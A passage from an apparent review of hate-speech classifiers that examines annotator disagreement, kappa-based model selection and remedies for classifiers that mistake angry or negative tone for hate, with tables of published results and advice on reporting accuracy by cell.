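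Disagreement between annotators seems to affect false alarms more than missed posts. *The Reliability Fallacy* (2025) merged HateXplain's hateful and offensive labels into "toxic" and again compared ALBERT on unanimous and majority-labelled data. ALBERT wrongly flagged 31% of normal posts in the unanimous data and 44% in the majority-labelled data, while the share of toxic posts it missed hardly changed (11% and 12%). In the majority-labelled data, about a third of the "normal" posts had a toxic label from one of their three annotators. If ALBERT flagged unanimously normal posts at the same rate in both tests, it must have flagged nearly 70% of these disputed ones. Many of its extra false alarms would then be posts that one annotator had also called toxic.

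### Where annotators draw the line

The test set that Muhumuza and colleagues used had 950 disputed posts. On 43% of them, all three annotators agreed that the post was objectionable but disagreed about whether it was "hateful" or "offensive".

HateXplain's annotators also highlighted the words that led them to call a post hateful or offensive. Muhumuza and colleagues compared the highlights of pairs of annotators who had labelled the same split post. For 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. The average overlap was about the same for pairs who chose the same label. Muhumuza and colleagues infer from this that annotators noticed the same evidence but set different thresholds for hate. That seems likely, but a careless annotator could highlight an obvious slur and choose hastily between two similar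 labels. As Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge, three annotators per post are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

They also tried to make BERT handle disputed labels better. One version learned the share of votes for each label, so two votes for "hateful" and one for "offensive" counted as two-thirds hateful and one-third offensive. Another learned to predict the labels of 106 individual annotators and averaged the predictions. The last column of the table below shows the average probability that each version assigned to its wrong answers on posts where annotators were split between "hateful" and "offensive".

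| Training labels | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Accuracy, hateful/offensive splits | Confidence when wrong on those splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80% | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| Share of votes | 80% | 58% | 61% | 65% |
| Individual annotators | 83% | 55% | 55% | 50% |

Neither method made BERT more accurate on disputed posts, though both made it less confident in its errors. But accuracy is an odd measure for a model that has learned to represent disagreement. If two-thirds of people would call a post hateful, a model that gives it a two-thirds chance of being hateful describes their opinions correctly, even though its prediction would count as an error if two of the three people sampled chose "offensive".

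Muhumuza and colleagues recommend replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a graded scale of harm. This could reduce forced choices between similar labels, but a platform that removes posts would still need to set a cutoff on the scale.

### Kappa and the Singapore audit

When one label is much more common than another, two people can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

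κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a person and a classifier each label 40 of 100 posts hateful. If they assigned these labels at random, both labels would be "hateful" for 16% of posts and "not hateful" for 36%, so chance agreement is 52%. If they agree on 72% of posts, kappa is (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.42, which means they achieve about 42% of the possible improvement over chance.

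Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, used kappa to choose a language model for an audit of online hate in Singapore. The audit covered English, Chinese and Malay comments from 2025 on Facebook, Reddit and YouTube. Ferrara compared eight open models with human labels on 211 deliberately difficult comments. Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest kappa, 0.42, and the other seven ranged from 0.17 to 0.36. Bigger models weren't reliably better. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, beat a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, although Ferrara ran the larger model in a compressed form that may have weakened it.

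The models differed greatly in how often they flagged comments as hateful. Gemma 2 caught 84% of the hateful comments, but only 43% of those it flagged were hateful. Mistral Small caught 25%, and 70% of its flags were correct. By these figures, Gemma flagged about twice as many comments as humans had labelled hateful, and Mistral about a third as many. Ferrara concludes that language models can't measure the absolute amount of hate, and instead bases the audit's main findings on comparisons between languages and target groups.

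Phi-4 did much better on 89 comments that Ferrara sampled to represent the labels used in the audit, with a kappa of 0.91 and an accuracy of 95%. Its low score on the first test therefore seems to be due to the difficulty of the comments. Difficulty doesn't fully explain the results of a version of Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1, which was too cautious on both sets. Its kappa was 0.36 on the difficult comments and only 0.43 on the representative ones.

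The audit doesn't show whether 0.42 is close to the best possible score. Ferrara describes the difficult set as ambiguous but doesn't report how often people agreed on it. If human agreement was also about 0.42, Phi-4 did as well as anyone could expect, but if it was 0.8, Phi-4 did badly. According to *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), agreement among HateXplain's annotators was 0.42 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for any number of annotators. This is only a loose comparison, because that figure includes easy posts as well as hard ones and the annotators had three labels to choose from.

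### Classifier errors and reasonable disagreement

Classifiers may have low accuracy on disputed posts because the posts are difficult, or because some have no single right answer. The best evidence for weighing these explanations comes from a study of sexism, which is not always hate speech.

In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) had three native speakers of the relevant dialect label each of 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian or Moroccan Arabic. All three annotators agreed on 66% of the comments. Bazaid and Zubiaga then tested GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models fine-tuned on the comments. The models were wrong on 30% to 45% of disputed comments and 9% to 23% of unanimous ones, depending on the model and dialect.

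Most of the disagreement seems to come from stable differences in what people consider sexist rather than from careless labelling. The annotators averaged 98% accuracy on comments with clear answers, and when they labelled 96 comments again in a later session, they repeated their earlier answer 93% of the time. Two different annotators agreed on only about 77% of the full set, a figure calculated from the share of unanimous comments.

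A fair assessment of a classifier should allow for these differences. When three annotators split 2–1, a randomly chosen one has a one-in-three chance of disagreeing with the majority label. An error rate of 30% to 45% on disputed comments is therefore similar to a human annotator's or somewhat worse. On HateXplain, BERT was wrong on about 400 of the 950 disputed posts, while a randomly chosen annotator would have disagreed with the majority on about 317. This comparison slightly favors the annotators, because each one's own vote helped decide the majority.

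Classifiers also make many errors on posts whose labels annotators agreed on. BERT misclassified about 190 HateXplain posts with unanimous labels, roughly a third of its errors. On the combined Arabic test set, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged as sexist around a fifth of the comments that all three annotators had judged not sexist. Many of its false alarms were on religious advice about modest dress. The fine-tuned models had the opposite weakness, missing 12% to 26% of the comments that all three annotators had judged sexist.

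GPT-5.6 Terra's errors on disputed comments were also systematic. It flagged 51% to 59% of the comments that only one annotator in three had called sexist, so its threshold for calling a comment sexist was lower than the annotators' average. On Moroccan comments, it agreed more often with the two annotators who used the sexist label freely (83% to 85%) than with the third, who used it less (73%). A platform could reasonably prefer either threshold, but it should choose one deliberately rather than accept its model's default.

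Sending disputed posts to human moderators would be sensible if software could identify them reliably, but it can't yet. Given a random pair of comments, one disputed and one unanimously labelled, Bazaid and Zubiaga's best model ranked the disputed one as more uncertain 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

None of these studies sorted disputed posts by emotion, so they don't show whether people disagree more about angry posts than calm ones. But disagreement alone can't explain HateBERT's 32% accuracy on harmless negative posts in GPT-HateCheck. Even if three people had split 2–1 on every post, a randomly chosen one of them would have matched the majority label 67% of the time. The labels come from prompts rather than votes, but Llama Guard 3 8B's 94% accuracy on the same posts suggests that few labels are wrong.

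## Attempts to remove the dependence on sentiment

Wrong and disputed labels explain only a small part of HateBERT's false alarms on harmless negative posts, so the classifiers have to improve. Researchers have adjusted scores, changed training data, supplied emotion labels and replaced small classifiers with language models given a written policy. Most were trying to fix other problems, such as bias towards particular groups, and none reported accuracy by hatefulness and emotion both before and after the change.

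### Correcting the scores

The easiest remedy is to adjust the classifier's scores without changing the classifier itself. Jin and colleagues measured how much each group's name shifted a model's scores on average, then subtracted that amount from the score of every post about the group. If a model scores sentences about Muslims 0.13 too high, a post about Muslims with a score of 0.65 drops to 0.52.

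Perspective improved the most. Its F1 for hateful posts, averaged over the seven groups, rose from 84% to 88%, mainly because it caught more hate against women and disabled people. But its recall for hate against black people fell from 97% to 84%. HateBERT's average F1 rose by only one point, to 80%. Its recall rose from 61% to 73% for hate against disabled people but fell from 86% to 79% for hate against black people.

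The correction barely helped ToxDect-roberta and Llama Guard 3, because it changes a classification only when it moves a score across the threshold. ToxDect-roberta scores sentences about black people 0.34 too high on average, but subtracting 0.34 from a score of 0.99 leaves 0.65, which is still above the threshold of 0.5.

Jin and colleagues did not try this on emotion, where it would probably work less well. Subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every negative post lowers the scores of hateful and harmless posts alike. HateBERT flags 77% of the hateful negative posts and 68% of the harmless ones, so unless it ranks the hateful ones much higher, a correction large enough to clear most of the harmless posts would also clear most of the hateful ones. Group names are easier to correct for because every group in GPT-HateCheck has many hateful and many harmless posts, whereas 85% of the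 negative posts are hateful.

### Relabelling training posts

Zhou and colleagues relabelled tweets whose translations from African American English were classified as non-toxic. This reduced dialect bias more than filtering the data or changing the training method did. But the resulting model, ToxDect-roberta, still had the largest group-name bias of the five models that Jin and colleagues tested. Relabelling can remove only the bias it targets, and tweets in standard English that were labelled toxic kept that label, whatever the reason for it.

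A version for sentiment might rewrite each angry post calmly and relabel the original as harmless if a classifier labeled the calm version harmless. But classifiers often miss calmly worded hate, so this procedure could mark hateful posts as harmless and train the next classifier to miss them too.

### Training on minimally edited pairs

Another approach is to train the classifier on pairs of posts that differ in only a few words but have opposite labels. The two posts share a topic, length and style, so the classifier can't use those to tell them apart. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an annotator took a post that calls immigrants "the antithesis of hard work" and replaced "immigrants" with "my brother". Both versions are equally scornful, so the pair trains the classifier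 to rely on the target rather than the scorn.

Many other pairs, however, change the sentiment along with the label, for example by replacing "hate" with "love". Sen and colleagues checked the edits against word lists and found that 55% of the hate-speech edits changed a positive or negative word, while 23% changed an identity term. A classifier trained on thousands of pairs in which sentiment and label change together is likely to rely on sentiment.

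Sen and colleagues trained BERT on posts that people had written to fool a classifier. Replacing half of these posts with edited versions lowered macro-F1 from 98% to 93% on new posts from the same collection, but raised it from 63% to 66% on tweets from a different collection.

A follow-up study, *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), tested the classifiers for false alarms on HateCheck and on real tweets that mention an identity group.

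| Classifier and test posts | Hateful posts caught, original training | Hateful posts caught, with edited pairs | Harmless posts flagged, original training | Harmless posts flagged, with edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, HateCheck | 65% | 87% | 24% | 8% |
| BERT, real tweets | 56% | 76% | 36% | 43% |
| Logistic regression, HateCheck | 53% | 72% | 45% | 50% |
| Logistic regression, real tweets | 7% | 47% | 12% | 31% |

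Training on edited pairs reduced false alarms only for BERT on HateCheck. On the real tweets, BERT caught far more hate after this training but also flagged more harmless posts. HateCheck may suit this training unusually well because its posts, like the edited pairs, were written to test classifiers.

Sen and colleagues found friendly posts such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" among those that only the newly trained BERT got right. They think the edits to emotional words may explain this. If so, part of the improvement came from using sentiment better, which would not help with angry counter-speech. BERT still flagged about 93 harmless HateCheck posts, and Sen and colleagues don't report how many were counter-speech.

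BERT wrongly flagged harmless posts most often when all its edited training pairs changed identity terms. Using a mixture of edits reduced these errors without lowering F1. To reduce reliance on sentiment, the mixture would need many pairs in which the label changes but the tone stays the same, along with angry and calm versions of the same harmless post.

### Giving the classifier the emotion

Some researchers have tried to improve hate detection by telling the classifier which emotion a post expresses. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues, Idiap Research Institute, Switzerland, 2025) tested this on tweets from US extremist accounts. It left out explicit hate, so the classifier had to separate 5,460 implicitly hateful tweets from 13,206 others.

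One copy of BERTweet, a BERT-style model trained on tweets, encoded the text. A second copy estimated the probability of anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise or something else. A small network then used both outputs to classify the text. In some versions, the network also received a paragraph of background written by the language model Llama 2.

| Input | Macro-F1 | Hateful tweets caught | Harmless tweets flagged |
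|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 77.1% | 82% | 21% |
| Text and emotion | 77.3% | 81% | 21% |
| Text and background | 77.3% | 80% | 20% |
| Text, emotion and background | 76.8% | 62% | 10% |

Cheremetiev and colleagues found that adding emotion as an input raised scores by about a quarter of a point, but scores typically varied by 0.6 points between training runs. They still conclude that emotion is a useful input. With all three inputs, the classifier raised half as many false alarms but missed twice as much hate. More elaborate ways of combining the inputs gained at most 0.7 points. HierSentNet and HS-EMO also found little or no benefit for hate detection.

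These averages don't show whether the emotion input changed the errors on angry posts. There is no particular reason to expect fewer errors, because a classifier that receives the emotion can use it as a shortcut.

Suppose a training set has 400 angry posts, of which 300 are hateful, and 600 other posts, of which 100 are hateful. The odds that a post is hateful are 3 to 1 if it is angry and 1 to 5 if it isn't. A classifier trained only on the emotion would learn that anger multiplies the odds of hate by 15. A classifier trained on the text as well would probably give anger less weight, but still some if anger helped to predict the labels.

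Changing the balance of the training set would remove this incentive. If each of the 100 harmless angry posts counted 15 times, the odds of hate would be 1 to 5 for angry posts as well, and anger by itself would no longer help predict hate. The emotion labels would then be useful for balancing the data rather than as an input. But the classifier might learn the peculiarities of those 100 posts. If most were about football, it might learn only that angry posts about football are harmless.

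Cheremetiev and colleagues gained more from better language models than from emotion information. Jasper, a model with 2 billion parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 81.7% from the text alone. Larger models can still rely on other shortcuts. NV-Embed, which has 7 billion parameters, gave "Muslims are stupid" a score of 0.68 and "Muslims are superior" 0.71, but "They are stupid" only 0.41. A claim of superiority can also be hateful, but naming the group clearly raised the score.

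### Looking up a written policy

A policy-based classifier receives a written definition of hate with each post, whereas a classifier with fixed labels applies the definition implied by its training data. *Classification is a RAG problem* describes a policy-based classifier called the Contextual Policy Engine, which Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025) built for the company Contextual AI. It searches a long policy document for passages relevant to a post, then passes them to a language model, which decides whether the post breaks the policy and explains why.

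They compared it with three services on HateCheck in April and May 2025. They report only each system's total number of false alarms, which puts an upper limit on its errors on counter-speech. The last column shows the worst case, in which all of a system's false alarms were on HateCheck's 314 counter-speech posts.

| System | Hateful posts caught | Harmless posts flagged | Counter-speech flagged, at most |
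|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, hate categories | 100% | 23 of 1,165 | 7% |
| Contextual Policy Engine | 99% | 43 of 1,165 | 14% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, hate category | 81% | 31 of 1,165 | 10% |
| Perspective, identity attack | 81% | 249 of 1,165 | 79% |

The first three systems must therefore handle at least 86% of the counter-speech correctly, whereas Llama 3 8B, prompted without special training, flagged most of it. But OpenAI's service did best without consulting a policy document, so these results don't show that consulting one helps. OpenAI's service also wrongly flagged 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts in the 2024 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, so good results on HateCheck don't guarantee good results on other datasets.

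In another experiment, which is more revealing about sentiment, Willats and colleagues put three new groups into HateCheck's templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters). With Trump voters on the policy's list of protected groups, the engine flagged 333 of 354 attacks on them. After the researchers took Trump voters off the list, it flagged at most 13 of the same posts. It did about as well when they removed either of the other groups.

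The posts were equally hostile before and after the change, so a classifier that relied on hostility alone could not have distinguished the two versions. The engine must also have used information about the target. However, the experiment doesn't test whether anger makes the engine misclassify a post that defends a protected group.

Removing furries from the policy's list also made the engine less accurate on posts about Trump voters. It caught 86% of the attacks instead of 94%, and allowed 80 of the 106 harmless posts instead of 90.

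### Training on contradictory policies

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) tried to block shortcuts while training CoPE, a 9-billion-parameter model that receives a policy and a post and answers 1 or 0. They wrote policies ranging from very permissive to very strict, and labelled the same posts under each. A post could count as hateful under one policy and harmless under another, so the model could not succeed by memorising which posts look hateful.

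For this to work, each policy must have a clear answer for nearly every post. The team had a language model rephrase each policy, then used a labelling tool based on GPT-4 to apply both versions to the same posts. They examined the disagreements and revised the wording until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9.

Small changes to a policy are better suited to removing a sentiment shortcut than changes in its strictness. In some subject areas, Chakrabarti and colleagues removed single categories from a policy, such as one protected group, and relabelled the posts. An attack on that group then changed from hateful to harmless while its tone stayed the same. Varying the strictness would not remove the shortcut by itself, because a model could learn to flag only extremely hostile posts under a permissive policy and mildly hostile ones under a strict policy, regardless of whom they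 attack.

On the developers' own hate-speech test, CoPE's F1 was 91%, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3 8B. On Ethos, a public dataset, CoPE and GPT-4o both scored 84% and Llama Guard 3 scored 83%. Chakrabarti and colleagues say their training eliminates reliance on shortcuts, but they report only overall scores, so readers can't tell whether it did.

### Definitions and separate questions

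The most recent comparison gives mixed support to written policies. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, October 2026) tested CoPE, two OpenAI language models and several "decision models", which choose from a list of answers and give each one a score. The table shows macro-F1 for five of the models when they were given each dataset's definition of hate speech.

| Model | HateCheck | Learning from the Worst | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
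|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.6% | 89.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.4% | 85.8% | 67.7% | 69.1% |
| Jev | 96.0% | 82.6% | 73.8% | 69.1% |
| CoPE | 93.6% | 82.6% | 64.1% | 67.6% |
| Decider | 73.0% | 58.6% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

HateCheck scores don't predict scores on the other datasets well. GPT-6 Sol led on the first three datasets but scored 12 points lower than Decider, a small open model, on the last. On HateXplain, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were labeled hateful. Some of these errors may reflect disputed labels. Still, even strong models have difficulty with posts that are rude but not hateful. When the options were "hateful", "offensive" and "normal", GPT-6 Sol classified 42% of the offensive HateXplain posts as hateful.

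Paschalides and colleagues also ran CoPE and the decision models without definitions. Adding a definition changed up to 28% of a model's answers. It significantly improved macro-F1 in 8 of 28 comparisons, lowered it in 8 and made no clear difference in 12. CoPE's score fell by about 2 points on every dataset, although its developers had trained it to follow written policies. However, a model that follows a definition correctly can still disagree with the labels if the annotators didn't follow that definition.

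In a further experiment, the researchers tried to separate hostility from hate. They asked whether a post targeted people for a protected characteristic and whether it was abusive, instead of asking whether it was hateful. For three of the four datasets, a post counted as hateful only if both answers were yes. In principle, an angry post about a delayed train should then not count as hateful, because it has no protected target. Neither should a post that condemns a slur, because the writer isn't abusing the group.

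Asking separate questions worked well for one weak model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, which had labeled almost every comment in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus hateful. The separate questions removed 1,255 of its false alarms. In 96% of these cases, the model had classified the comment as abusive but not aimed at a protected characteristic.

For most other models, the separate questions didn't help. Outside HateCheck, they significantly improved macro-F1 in 6 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in 11. On HateCheck, they improved none of the ten models. Decider's recall there fell from 76% to 17%, because one wrong "no" was enough for a hateful post to be labeled not hateful. Neither OpenAI model improved significantly on any dataset.

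### Current models on counter-speech

Paschalides and colleagues don't break down their HateCheck results by type of post. But GPT-6 Sol's macro-F1 of 97.6% means it raised at most about 77 false alarms, so it flagged no more than a quarter of the counter-speech. The true share is probably much smaller, since it would reach a quarter only if the model caught every hateful post and made all its mistakes on counter-speech.

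Wang and Song found that MiniMax M3.1 Flash wrongly flagged 27 posts that quote hate to condemn it, or 16% of such posts, with a margin from 11% to 22%. Even this model, the least accurate of the four they tested, did far better than Llama 3 8B, which flagged 94% of such posts.

Gligorić and colleagues further reduced errors on counter-speech with prompts that teach a language model the difference between using hateful words and mentioning them. These prompts are more focused than a general definition of hate because they deal with quotation directly. They don't address anger, so they would help with furious counter-speech only if the quoted words caused the error.

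Human review is another possible safeguard, but it is hard to choose which posts to send to moderators. Wang and Song asked each model for a confidence score. MiniMax gave a score of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so a rule that sent only its uncertain decisions for review would miss most of those errors.

### Smaller gaps and higher averages

The only direct evidence that accuracy can depend less on emotion comes from Llama Guard 3. The gap between its accuracy on harmless positive posts and on harmless negative posts is 9 points in the small version and 4 in the large one. But the large version is no more accurate than the small one on harmless posts without a detected emotion.

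The prompts about use and mention reduced errors on counter-speech, and the Contextual Policy Engine treated equally hostile posts differently depending on their target. Score correction narrowed some gaps between groups. The published results for edited pairs, emotion inputs and CoPE are mostly overall scores and error rates, which could improve even if angry but harmless posts were misclassified as often as before.

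### How to report results by cell

A report on a new remedy should give the number of posts and errors for each combination of hatefulness and sentiment, before and after the change. GPT-HateCheck, for example, has three hateful posts with a positive emotion and 2,976 with a negative one, and percentages alone would make the two groups look equally informative.

Each accuracy also needs a margin of error. For independent posts, Wilson's formula gives the lower and upper limits:

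(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the accuracy in the cell, *n* is the number of posts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a classifier gets none of three posts right, the interval runs from 0% to 56%. Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 posts if accuracy is near 90%, and about 385 if it is near 50%.

Paschalides and colleagues resampled their test set 10,000 times to measure how much the difference between two models varied. They kept posts from the same template together each time because those posts are not independent. They also required stronger evidence when they made many comparisons, since some differences will look significant by chance.

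Evaluations should report accuracy in the worst cell alongside overall accuracy, and mark tiny cells as untested. This can change which model looks best. On GPT-HateCheck, the large version of Llama Guard 3 beats the small one by 5 points overall, but the two are about equally accurate in their worst large cells.

Developers should also report how well polarity alone predicts the labels. On GPT-HateCheck, flagging every negative post gives 88% accuracy. *Towards Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) provides a more refined baseline, a simple classifier that adds up scores for how pleasant, intense and dominant a text's words are. The paper finds that this method can compete with neural networks, including GPT-based models. On a test set where this is true, a high score is weak evidence that a classifier understands who is attacking whom. However, slurs also have unpleasant scores, so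 this baseline detects slurs as well as emotional tone.

A remedy should be compared with simply moving the classifier's threshold. If a remedy lowers the share of harmless negative posts flagged from 68% to 48%, but also lowers the share of hateful negative posts flagged from 77% to 57%, the classifier separates the two no better than before. Paschalides and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the decision model Laya. Asking it separate questions instead of a single one raised its macro-F1 on HateXplain from 73.3% to 77.5%, but keeping the single question and choosing a new threshold from 200 labelled posts raised it to 79.5%.
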